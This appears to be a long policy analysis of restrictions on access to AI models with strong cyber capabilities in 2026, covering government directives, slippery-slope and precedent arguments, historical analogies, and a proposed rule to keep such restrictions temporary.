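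Critics had warned of this kind of pressure before the directive arrived. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the government's role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that if a developer needs only the government's approval to start earning revenue, officials can demand concessions in return, and later demands may have nothing to do with safety.

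The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence that revenge alone does not explain its action against Anthropic. It restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after it restricted Fable 5, although it had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, and Axios concluded that Anthropic was no longer being singled out. But the process still differed, since OpenAI received a request and had a month of talks before a delayed launch, while Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice of a recall.

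That difference also has an innocent explanation. Fable 5 was already on sale, and if the Politico report is accurate, the government had tried asking first. A neutral official who believed the bypass was dangerous might have done the same. So the record doesn't establish that the government acted out of hostility. But because the government gave no detailed reasons, a neutral decision would have looked much the same from outside as a hostile one.

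Other companies had reason to be careful either way. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that the government's ability to switch off its models would worry investors. RUSI adds that Trump and other officials favoured the government taking stakes in AI companies, as it had in the chipmaker Intel. If that happened, officials deciding on a model's release would have a financial interest in one of the competitors.

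Companies can also benefit from cooperating. Just Security argues that they often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and that the order could empower both the industry and the White House. A developer with close contacts in Washington knows what the reviewers want, and a customer on the list of trusted partners gets a new model before its competitors. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations in August and found no published criteria for approval. The same system could therefore harm a company that officials dislike and protect established companies from newcomers.

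### What allied countries learned

Foreign customers had no warning on 12 June. A bank in Frankfurt that had built Fable 5 into its software lost the model that Friday night because the US Commerce Department had sent a letter to a company in San Francisco. The bank could switch to Opus 4.8 or another supplier, so this interrupted its use of AI without ending it. But neither the bank nor the German government had any say in when Fable 5 would return.

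American customers lost Fable 5 at the same time as foreign customers only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. If it had been able to verify nationality, the suspension would have applied only to foreigners, and fewer Americans would have had a reason to complain. A future directive might work that way, and the better identity checks that developers are already introducing for their cyber models would make it easier to carry out.

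Allied leaders had little influence on the outcome. Amodei met French President Macron during the G7 summit in Evian in mid-June, where European leaders also met Trump and the heads of several AI companies. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive. US and foreign technology and security executives prepared a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls and commit to a transparent process for assessing AI risks.

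RUSI expected the suspension to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to develop or at least run important AI systems without depending on foreign companies. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, with plans for computing infrastructure and European open-source tools. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

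The suspension can't have caused these plans, because governments and companies take more than a few days to prepare them. But it gave the plans' supporters a concrete example of the danger they had been describing. The plans may not bring independence, and RUSI itself doubts that any country can achieve it fully. A British model that is a year behind Fable would protect its users from a cut-off, but they would be using a worse model the rest of the time.

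Open-weight models are a cheaper safeguard against losing access, because no foreign government can switch off a model that runs on a bank's own computers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warned that American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. An export control meant to protect American security could therefore make other countries more dependent on China.

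An American supplier could try to reassure its foreign customers as Microsoft has in Europe, by promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services there. Anthropic objected to the directive it received but obeyed it the same evening. Disobeying would have been a considerable legal risk, and a promise to sue would not have kept Fable 5 running that weekend.

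## Can a temporary restriction set a lasting precedent?

It can, and Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview probably led the US government to get involved in release decisions sooner. There is much less evidence that Anthropic's approach led OpenAI to restrict its own cyber models, because OpenAI had planned and built most of its system before April 2026. Commercial incentives can also keep a restriction in place without any precedent, especially for specialised models that few customers need.

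### What the claim has to show

The Stimson Center's warning about dangerous precedents is hard to test because it doesn't specify a later decision or a date by which one should happen. Volokh (2003), a law professor, offers a more usable version in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He defines a slippery slope as a situation where decision A, which you might like, materially increases the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose.

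Here A is Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos Preview. B could be another developer's restriction, a government's approval of individual customers, or a company's refusal to sell a model that is no more dangerous than its competitors' products. The claim is then that

P(B | A) > P(B | not A)

so B is likelier after the restriction than it would have been without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, so the second probability has to be a guess.

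Volokh answers the common objection that A and B are easy to tell apart by asking whether other people will draw the line in the same place. A dangerous new model does differ from an ordinary one, but Anthropic can't decide where OpenAI, the Commerce Department or its own future managers will draw that line.

Several of Volokh's mechanisms apply to companies, even though he wrote about voters, legislators and judges, and a company doesn't need a majority to restrict its own product.

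### Cheaper the second time

One decision can make another more likely just by lowering its cost. Volokh's example is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it, but 30% of each group that wants cameras votes no because of the expense. A system with face recognition gets 42% of the vote (60% × 70%) and fails, while plain cameras get 56% (80% × 70%) and pass. A few years later, someone proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost, and 60% vote for it. The people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the face recognition they opposed, even though nobody has changed their mind.

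A developer that restricts a model has to pay for identity checks, filters and staff to read applications. Suppose this system costs Kestrel's developer 30, and restricting Kestrel is worth 50 to it. Restricting its next, less dangerous model is worth only 5, in harm prevented or in extra profit. The developer would not have built the system for a benefit of 5, but it already has the system and adding another model costs only 1, so it restricts that model too.

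OpenAI announced its programme as a pilot on 5 February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it added tiers for users willing to prove that they were defenders, and offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber. It later used the same kind of vetting for GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic likewise extended its verification programme to the cyber functions of Opus and Sonnet. Vetting may also have become cheaper for newcomers to set up. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI checked IDs through Persona, which Anthropic also uses, so a third developer could presumably buy the same service.

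The models were also becoming more dangerous, so this isn't clear proof of the mechanism. The effect of lower costs would be easier to see if a company used its existing checks to restrict a model that posed no special danger.

A restriction can also make it easier for the government to impose another. Volokh argues that a gun register could make confiscation more likely because the police would know whose homes to search. Developers' identity checks could likewise help the government enforce an export order aimed only at foreigners.

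### What the public gets used to

People who have no time to study a question often treat the existence of a rule as evidence that the rule is right. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, for example, may infer from Congress's ban that the drug is dangerous. Volokh calls this the "is-ought heuristic" and considers it a reasonable shortcut in many cases. He expects it to have more influence when the subject is complicated, people don't already feel strongly about it, and they trust the institution that made the rule. The release of AI models is complicated, but trust is more doubtful, since some experts dismissed the restriction on Mythos Preview as marketing.

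The precedent a policy sets also depends on which justification people remember. Volokh gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph drivers who break the law, and others that it may record anything in a public place.

Anthropic's decision can also be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that a developer may hold back a model while it has a dangerous skill no other model has and defenders are using the time to repair software. The broad reading is that developers may choose who uses advanced AI. The narrow justification expires when competitors' models gain the same skill, but the broad one never expires. Volokh points out that as people forget the original debate, advocates can cite an old decision for a principle it was not based on.

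The history of GPT-2 is a reason to doubt that this effect is strong. OpenAI restricted GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so anyone who followed the field had seen two prominent examples by 2021. These early restrictions didn't stop a mass market from developing. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and for the next few years it and its competitors sold much more capable models to almost anyone with an account.

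People showed little sign in June 2026 of having accepted restricted access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Trump administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, without a law or a process. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. But both were criticising the government, and people may resent officials choosing customers but accept a company doing the same.

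### Who gains from keeping others out

A decision can also create a group that benefits from extending it. Volokh imagines a law that allows the sale of marijuana but not its advertising. The law would create a large industry, which would then lobby for the right to advertise.

Early users of restricted models could become such a group. OpenAI says the participants in its trusted access programme include US Bank and the security companies Zscaler and SpecterOps. A security company with access has an advantage over its competitors for as long as they can't use the same model. Intelligence agencies might gain too. Leicht imagines the National Security Agency holding a stock of undisclosed software flaws, and suggests it would like to know which of them a new model can find, so that it could use those flaws before anyone repairs them. A longer restriction would give it more time.

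This is speculation about motives, and the best-known lobbying of 2026 sought the opposite. Technology and security executives prepared an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift its controls. But a company that wanted to protect its exclusive access would be unlikely to say so in an open letter.

Opening access partway can also weaken opposition to the remaining restrictions. Volokh notes that some people oppose restricting a universal benefit to only the poor because fewer voters would then defend it, making further cuts easier. The launch of Fable 5 may have had a similar effect, since it left mainly security testers, biologists and AI researchers with a reason to complain.

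### When a restriction prevents a stricter one

A temporary restriction can also make lasting control less likely. Volokh accepts that blocking a modest measure sometimes makes a drastic one more likely, because it angers people who think something must be done. Suppose Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April without cyber safeguards, and criminals had used it to shut down a chain of hospitals. Congress might have responded by requiring a licence for every new model. If so, Anthropic's restriction reduced the risk of the lasting control that the Stimson Center fears.

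A restriction may also encourage a competitor to present itself as more open. In April, OpenAI published a cybersecurity plan whose first pillar was "Democratizing cyber defense". TechInformed reports that OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting advanced cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations. The second position looks like a criticism of Project Glasswing. The difference was smaller in practice than one would expect from the slogan, because anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in a separate application, as Willison pointed out.

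### Does a restriction pay?

A limited release costs a developer sales, so competition should normally end it. But it may cost less than it seems if computing power is as scarce as Leicht argues. In May he described Anthropic as so short of computing power that it was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one owned by its rival xAI.

Suppose a developer can serve 100 units of work a month. Its vetted customers want all 100 and pay 125 for each, which brings in 12,500. To attract the general public, the developer would have to lower the price to 50, and it would earn only 5,000 because it has no capacity for the extra customers. If its capacity grows to 300 and the vetted customers still want 100, opening the model brings in 15,000, compared with 12,500 under the restriction. In this example, the restriction earns more until capacity reaches 250.

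However, scarcity explains a high price better than it explains vetting. The developer could sell its 100 units to whoever paid 125, without checking who they were. Anthropic also no longer charges more for Mythos than for Fable.

Protection from copying is a more durable motive for restricting access. Leicht cites reports that developers such as DeepSeek, which he puts six to nine months behind the leaders, owe part of their success to distillation, which requires almost unlimited access to a better model's answers. If a company has only six months to recover its research costs before a cheap imitation appears, it has good reason to check who its customers are. That reason lasts as long as the model is worth copying, even after defenders have repaired their software.

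When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it said it was seeing more misuse by malicious hackers and by groups trying to distil its models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI also said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. That capability would justify checking customers even if nobody wanted to copy the model.

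The main pressure to widen access to a model comes from competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. A company in Anthropic's position can't easily tell new shareholders that it is keeping its best general product from most of its customers. Leicht adds that wider access brings a developer into new markets and earns it goodwill from governments. Open-weight models increase the pressure, because few people will go through an identity check for something they can download.

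These pressures are much stronger for general models than for cyber models. Millions of people might pay for a better general model, so holding it back is expensive. Most buyers of a cyber model are professionals, and many will stay customers even if they have to prove who they are. A developer that cared only about profit would open its general models quickly and keep vetting the users of its cyber models, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. The long restriction on cyber functions is therefore weak evidence that anyone was following a precedent.

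### Precedent or common cause?

Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users within a week, the White House was considering a review of new models by early May, and President Trump signed an order on 2 June. Anthropic's restriction may have set a precedent for these steps, but they would have followed in much the same sequence if each developer and the government had simply reacted to models becoming good at hacking. Several developers' models were reaching that point at about the same time, and Anthropic would have acted first because its model was ready first.

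The order of events is stronger evidence of influence when the later steps were unlikely to happen anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's decision influenced OpenAI. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of restricting its cyber model with that influence and an 80% chance without it, then learning that OpenAI did so raises the probability of influence only to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that Anthropic's decision influenced the government, and that government review had a 50% chance with that influence and a 10% chance without it. Learning that the government introduced review then raises the probability of influence to 83% (0.5 ÷ 0.6). These percentages are invented, but from what we know, OpenAI's restriction was more likely to happen without Anthropic's influence than government review was.

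OpenAI was already moving towards restricting cyber models four months before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reports that its models' scores on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and that the company expected the trend to continue. Reuters' *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reported that the company also said it would soon introduce tiered access for people working on cyber defence.

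OpenAI carried out much of this plan in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In a blog post that Fortune (2026) quoted, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions, including trusted access for advanced capabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers sent risky requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5 four months later, so if either company copied the fallback idea from the other, it was probably Anthropic.

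Anthropic may still have influenced the timing or strictness of OpenAI's April release. Willison noticed that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Anthropic, but this is little evidence either way because companies seldom credit competitors. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 later that month is more informative. The model did about as well as Mythos Preview on some independent hacking tests, but OpenAI put it on general sale and relied on filters instead of restricting access. Evidently, neither the model's hacking skill nor Anthropic's example was enough to make OpenAI hold back a general model.

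The government's case is different because officials said openly that Mythos had prompted them to act. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which future AIs that "also potentially create vulnerabilities" would have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". MeriTalk places his remarks directly after Anthropic's limited release, and Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) describes the plan as a vetting system for models like Mythos. O'Brien reports that David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

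But these officials were talking about what Mythos could do and what Amodei had said about it, and neither cited the decision to restrict access as a model to follow. Officials would probably still have been alarmed if Anthropic had given the same warning while selling a filtered version. The restriction may have made the warning more convincing, since a company rarely turns away customers for no reason. In April, though, Fortune (2026) quoted a podcast remark in which Sacks, one of Anthropic's best-known critics, gave a different reason for believing the warning. He offered the common-cause explanation, saying it made sense that models which were better at coding would also be better at finding bugs.

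The government had other reasons to act. The Decoder calls Mythos the trigger but also mentions growing public concern about AI in both parties and Sacks's departure as the White House's AI chief. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) points out that many of the ideas under discussion came from President Biden's order, which Trump had revoked on his first day. Under that order, companies would have sent the government their safety test results before release. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) says the new plan is based on Britain's approach, and adds that other developers would soon have similar systems and might be less cautious than Anthropic.

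One part of Trump's order does resemble Anthropic's restriction. It lets developers and the government choose trusted partners who get a model before the public. This goes beyond the exchange of test results that Axios describes in Biden's order. Officials may have taken the idea from Project Glasswing or from OpenAI's programme. In May, Leicht already thought the government was considering "making the virtuous early example into a general rule".

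Some officials, however, wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A week after Hassett's remark, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that the administration had walked back the comparison with drug approval. The order Trump eventually signed made review voluntary.

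The table sets out what evidence would separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | Favours a common cause if | Favours precedent if | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When planning began | Before 7 April | After 7 April | OpenAI planned before; the White House revived older ideas afterwards |
| Reasons people gave | They cited what models could do | They cited Anthropic's decision to restrict | Officials cited Mythos's abilities and Amodei's warning |
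| Design of the restriction | It followed earlier plans | It copied Project Glasswing | OpenAI extended its February programme; the order's partner stage resembles Glasswing |
| Models with no new danger | They stayed open | Developers restricted them too | No clear case |

GPT-5.6 comes closest to a clear case in the last row. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, yet the government asked for a restriction. But the model was a large advance on its predecessors, so officials may have been worried about the model itself.

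On this evidence, a common cause explains most of what OpenAI did. The announcement of Mythos probably made the government act sooner, but the warning seems to have mattered more than the restriction. Minutes or other private records could change this assessment if they showed that OpenAI's managers or White House staff had discussed Project Glasswing as an example to copy.

None of this settles the Stimson Center's main fear, which is about less friendly companies in the future. The clearest confirmation would be a company withholding a model with no new dangerous ability and citing Mythos to justify it. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 come closest so far, but Anthropic justified them by the danger of speeding up other developers, not by its April decision.

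### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists restricted their own work in the 1970s, and the restriction led to government rules. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments, such as giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses.

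The general pause ended in February 1975 at a conference the letter had called for, held at Asilomar in California. The participants replaced the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, but still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded, with four levels of laboratory containment. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as researchers gained experience and found the risks smaller than they had feared. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions or were exempt.

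The pause drew in politicians, much as Anthropic's warning did. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, then passed a local law on the subject. Congress considered national legislation but never passed it. The voluntary pause did leave lasting rules, since the NIH guidelines and the local committees that apply them still exist, but those rules became looser.

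The biologists had no commercial reason to prolong the pause, since it stopped their own experiments too, whereas Anthropic's staff and partners kept using Mythos Preview while everyone else waited. The danger the biologists were studying also turned out to be smaller than expected, and further experiments could show this. But independent tests have confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits, and newer models are better still. Even if an older model were found to be harmless, that would not show that newer ones are safe.

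### The degraded GPS signal

The US government restricted the Global Positioning System (GPS) in a way that resembles the split between Fable and Mythos. From 1990 it added errors to the civilian signal so that an enemy could not use it to aim weapons precisely. Civilian positions could be wrong by about 100 metres, while the American military used an encrypted signal without these errors.

In 1996 President Clinton announced that he intended to end the practice within ten years, and that the president would review it every year from 2000. He ended it on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight. By then the armed forces had shown that they could deny the signal in a particular region, so they no longer needed to degrade it for everyone. Civilian users could also correct the errors by using ground stations at known positions, which measured the error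 and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard itself ran such a service for ships.

The government kept the encrypted military signal, and for some years it could have switched the errors back on. In 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without that function.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The US government owned GPS and gave the civilian signal away, so it lost no subscribers by degrading the signal and earned nothing from exclusivity. The danger was also fairly stable, because a position accurate to ten metres was about as useful to an enemy in 2000 as in 1990, whereas AI developers release a more capable model every few months. Finally, the armed forces could deny the signal in a war zone without affecting drivers elsewhere, but an AI developer's filters work by topic, so they block honest security testers along with attackers.

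## What rules would keep a restriction temporary?

The US government set a time limit on degrading its GPS signal and stopped about six years early. Anthropic set no time limit on its restriction of Mythos Preview. Just Security wrote that people were "relieved—rather than protected" when Anthropic held the model back, because they had depended on one company's choice. They also depend on Anthropic to end the restriction.

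Researchers, critics and Anthropic itself have proposed parts of a rule that would keep a restriction temporary. The most important parts are a date on which the restriction ends unless the developer justifies it again, and someone outside the company who can reject that justification. Appeals and notices would make a restriction fairer but wouldn't shorten it much.

### What the law requires

The main AI laws in force in the EU and in US states by December 2026 don't require developers to justify, limit or end a restriction on access.

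The EU's AI Act mostly pushes developers towards caution. Those with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and Article 93 lets the European Commission ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act doesn't let the Commission make them widen access to one. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should consider phased access, but the code sets no limit on how long a phase may last. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish a model's weights.

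California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The developer doesn't have to justify those restrictions or say when they will end. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

Some more general laws might help in narrow cases. EU competition law can force a dominant company to supply a customer, but usually only if a refusal would eliminate competition, which is hard to show while OpenAI and Google sell similar models. EU data protection law lets individuals contest fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A researcher in Lyon who fails an automated identity check might use that right, but a company couldn't. Laws against misleading customers might cover a model that secretly gives worse answers, although Anthropic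 could reply that it had disclosed this in its system card.

### An end date

The simplest proposal is an "N-1" rule, under which "the latest models are restricted, but one generation older is open for use". Rosenquist, a security commentator, suggests it in *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted*. The older model would open automatically with the next release, so nobody would have to persuade the developer to open it.

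The rule would have worked badly for Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so Mythos Preview would have opened after nine weeks. But Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or only somewhat stronger, so attackers would have got most of the capability Anthropic was still withholding. A developer could also postpone the opening by calling its next model a minor update.

A fixed period avoids both problems. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a window in which selected defenders get a model first and the developer publishes the weights on a set date. The window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put their protection in place before that date and before skilled attackers get an equal tool some other way. If both groups succeed at random but constant rates, the probability of this is

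μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' rate, λ is the attackers' rate, and τ is the length of the window in years. Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so attackers need about 1.05 years on average. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2. A three-month window then succeeds 35% of the time, a six-month window 52%, and a one-year window 64%. A window that never closes succeeds 68% of the time, so almost all of the benefit comes in the first year.

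The model simplifies a lot by treating all the defenders as one and ignoring faulty repairs, and nobody knew the real rates in April 2026. That uncertainty is a reason to set an end date but allow renewal, although renewal can become a habit. Congress has put expiry dates on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad, and has renewed it several times since 2008.

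A restriction based on a model's capabilities may still need conditions for relaxing it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends such conditions for an international limit on computing power, because computing power is only a proxy for danger. It suggests that restrictions based directly on a capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level, might not need them. But the harm that a hacking model can do also depends on how many systems people have repaired and what attackers can already download, and both can change even if the model doesn't.

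### Conditions, reasons and appeals

Kembery and colleagues recommend that companies publish access policies "clearly specifying criteria for roll-forward, roll-back, and non-release decisions". Roll-forward means widening access and roll-back means narrowing it. Anthropic's condition in April was that safeguards would block the most dangerous outputs. This was a start, but the company named no test that the safeguards had to pass.

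Developers could be required to make a safety case, a method borrowed from aviation and energy regulation, for continuing to withhold a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes a safety case as a claim about a system's safety, together with the supporting evidence, assumptions and remaining uncertainties. Özcan and colleagues want public safety institutes to develop risk thresholds and testing methods, which would stop a developer from setting itself an easy or impossible test.

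Few proposals offer much help to users who are refused access. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, object that laboratories decide which researchers get access, what they can study and when to revoke access. They call for "real governance standards" but don't describe an appeals process. Kembery and colleagues ask governments to consider how to help people who lose access.

An appeal could be simple. The developer would publish its criteria and tell a refused applicant which one they failed to meet, unless the answer would help an impostor. Petra, the hypothetical bug hunter, would then not have to guess why she was refused. Someone outside the company could then check the decision.

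### Notice and research access

Fortune wrote that Anthropic had "buried" its hidden limits on Fable 5 in the system card. Anthropic soon replaced the hidden limits with visible notices, but it could reverse that decision. A binding rule would require a notice with each limited answer, because users need to know when an answer is worse than the model could have given.

Outside researchers also need access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. In September 2026, the ITPro headline *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* suggested that even a government tester could lose access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release in November, so any lapse in access was temporary.

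Asawa and Gonzalez propose new public-interest institutions, funded by governments, industry and philanthropists, that would work with advanced models and advise policymakers. They compare their proposal with patents, which give inventors temporary protection in exchange for publishing what they know.

A guarantee of access for outside researchers should state how long it lasts and who is liable if something goes wrong. Otherwise, a university's lawyers may block access that the developer has already granted. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. Six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Between five and seven didn't assign liability; two rounds of AI-assisted coding gave slightly different counts. Most programmes' terms also left it unclear whether a researcher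 could start work without further approval from their university.

### A decision under statute

In June 2026, Anthropic twice called for government officials to have the power to block unsafe releases. It first did so on 10 June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for legislation. Two days later, when the government ordered it to cut off foreign users, Anthropic repeated the proposal and said officials should use a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

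The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. A government agency could then act if it found one of four failures:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
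- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models, and in extreme cases it could restrict access to a model already on sale. Anthropic lists several options for limiting this power. The agency might have to sue, and emergency measures would lapse after a set period "if a court does not uphold them". It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. Lawmakers could choose among these options, so none is guaranteed.

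If all these rules had been in force, the government would have found it much harder to issue the June directive. It had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of one bypass, which by itself matches none of the four failures. If officials had claimed an emergency, a court would soon have had to review their evidence.

OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, is weaker because its evaluator can't block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and it expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's plan partly weaken that charge because they exempt small competitors.

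The framework's enforcement powers can only stop or limit a release, and no provision makes a developer widen access to a model it is holding back. The duty to publish a system card would apply only to models on general access, so Anthropic could have given Mythos Preview to its partners without one. Anthropic published one anyway, but a more secretive developer would have had to cover such a model only in its six-monthly risk report. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the idea behind the emergency measures to developers, so that a company's restriction lapses unless an outside body upholds it.

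### A one-page rule

The rule below combines these proposals. Its wording and time limits are only illustrative. The reviewer is a public body created by statute, and courts can overrule it.

1. This rule applies to any capability that a developer offers to selected users and withholds from the public. A new model with the same capability does not restart the clock.
2. On the first day, the developer publishes the capability, its test results, measurable conditions for opening, and its criteria for choosing users. After two months it reports its progress.
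3. The restriction ends after four months. Any customer can then use the capability through the developer's service, under its normal terms. The developer need not publish the weights.
4. The reviewer may renew the restriction for three months at a time. The developer must show that attackers can't easily get an equal capability elsewhere, that defenders are using the delay, and that a narrower restriction would not be enough. Protection from competitors is not a ground for renewal.
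5. Refused applicants get a reason within two weeks, unless it would help an impostor, and may appeal to the reviewer.
6. Users get a notice whenever a safeguard blocks, redirects or weakens an answer.
7. Within one month, the reviewer chooses independent researchers who get access for at least a year and may publish their findings.
8. If the reviewer refuses renewal but the safeguards have failed their tests, the developer may continue to vet users. It must then admit everyone who meets the reviewer's criteria.

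Four months would give software makers the usual 90 days to prepare a fix and their customers about a month to install it.

### The rule applied to Mythos Preview

| Date in 2026 | What the rule would have required | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Test results, measurable conditions, selection criteria and an end date of 7 August | Published test results and a general condition, without a date |
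| 7 June | A progress report on safeguards | Said on 2 June that sufficient safeguards did not exist, and launched Fable 5 on 9 June |
| 7 August | Opening, or a case for renewal | Continued the restriction |
| 7 November | Opening, or a second case for renewal | Continued it, with verified access since 6 October |

The April duties would have required little more from Anthropic, because its system card already contained most of the evidence. The main changes would have been the date and access for outside researchers by 7 May.

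The progress report would have been due in June, two days before Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic would have had to publish the results that changed its mind about safeguards, or explain why it had none. The launch would have made the general capabilities available two months early. The deadline for the cyber functions would still have been counted from April, because Mythos 5 offered much the same ones. The biology functions, which Anthropic first withheld in June, would have had their own deadline of 9 October. The rule would also have forbidden the hidden limits on AI research requests. Because the rule binds only developers, it would not have affected the export control directive.

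By 7 August, tests of Kimi K3 had shown that rivals were catching up faster on attacks against weakly defended networks than on browser exploits. A reviewer could reasonably have renewed the restriction on writing exploits for well-protected software and opened access to simpler functions, if Kimi K3's weights had been released by then.

The November decision would have been harder, because AISI's estimates imply that open-weight models had caught up by then, while Anthropic's forecast implies that they hadn't. Repairs were also going much better at the large partners than in open-source software. Because the rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, Anthropic would have had to test Mythos Preview against GLM-5.3, the strongest evidence that open-weight models had caught up. It would probably have been allowed to restrict exploit writing for another three months, but not flaw finding,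 where its lead was doubtful from the start.

### Where the rule would fail

Suppose Anthropic's filters had failed their tests just before 7 August. A strict deadline would have forced the company to release a dangerous model, but if the reviewer always granted more time, the deadline would have no effect. Clause 8 avoids both problems by keeping the safeguards in place but no longer letting the developer choose the users. Petra would get access if she met the reviewer's criteria, but an extortionist still wouldn't. A developer that prefers to choose its own customers would therefore have a reason to finish its safeguards on time. However, somebody would have to process thousands of applications, and the developer may lack the computing power to serve everyone who qualifies.

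The reviewer would also have to decide when two models have the same capability. Mythos 5.2 is stronger than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could claim a new time limit for whatever the older model couldn't do. That is fair if the new model can break into systems the old one couldn't. But a developer that releases a slightly better model every three months could withhold something indefinitely. AISI's simulated networks would help by giving the reviewer a yes-or-no test of whether a model can get into a network that earlier models couldn't.

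The duties in the first month should stay light, because a developer can avoid the rule entirely by keeping a model for its own staff. Heavy duties might lead a developer to do that with the next model like Mythos, and defenders would then lose their head start.

Finally, the rule suits software flaws better than biological risks. A software company can repair a browser in weeks, but nobody can prepare a country for new pathogens in four months. A reviewer who took the repair condition literally would either release the biology functions too early or keep renewing the restriction for years.

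### The case for permanent tiers

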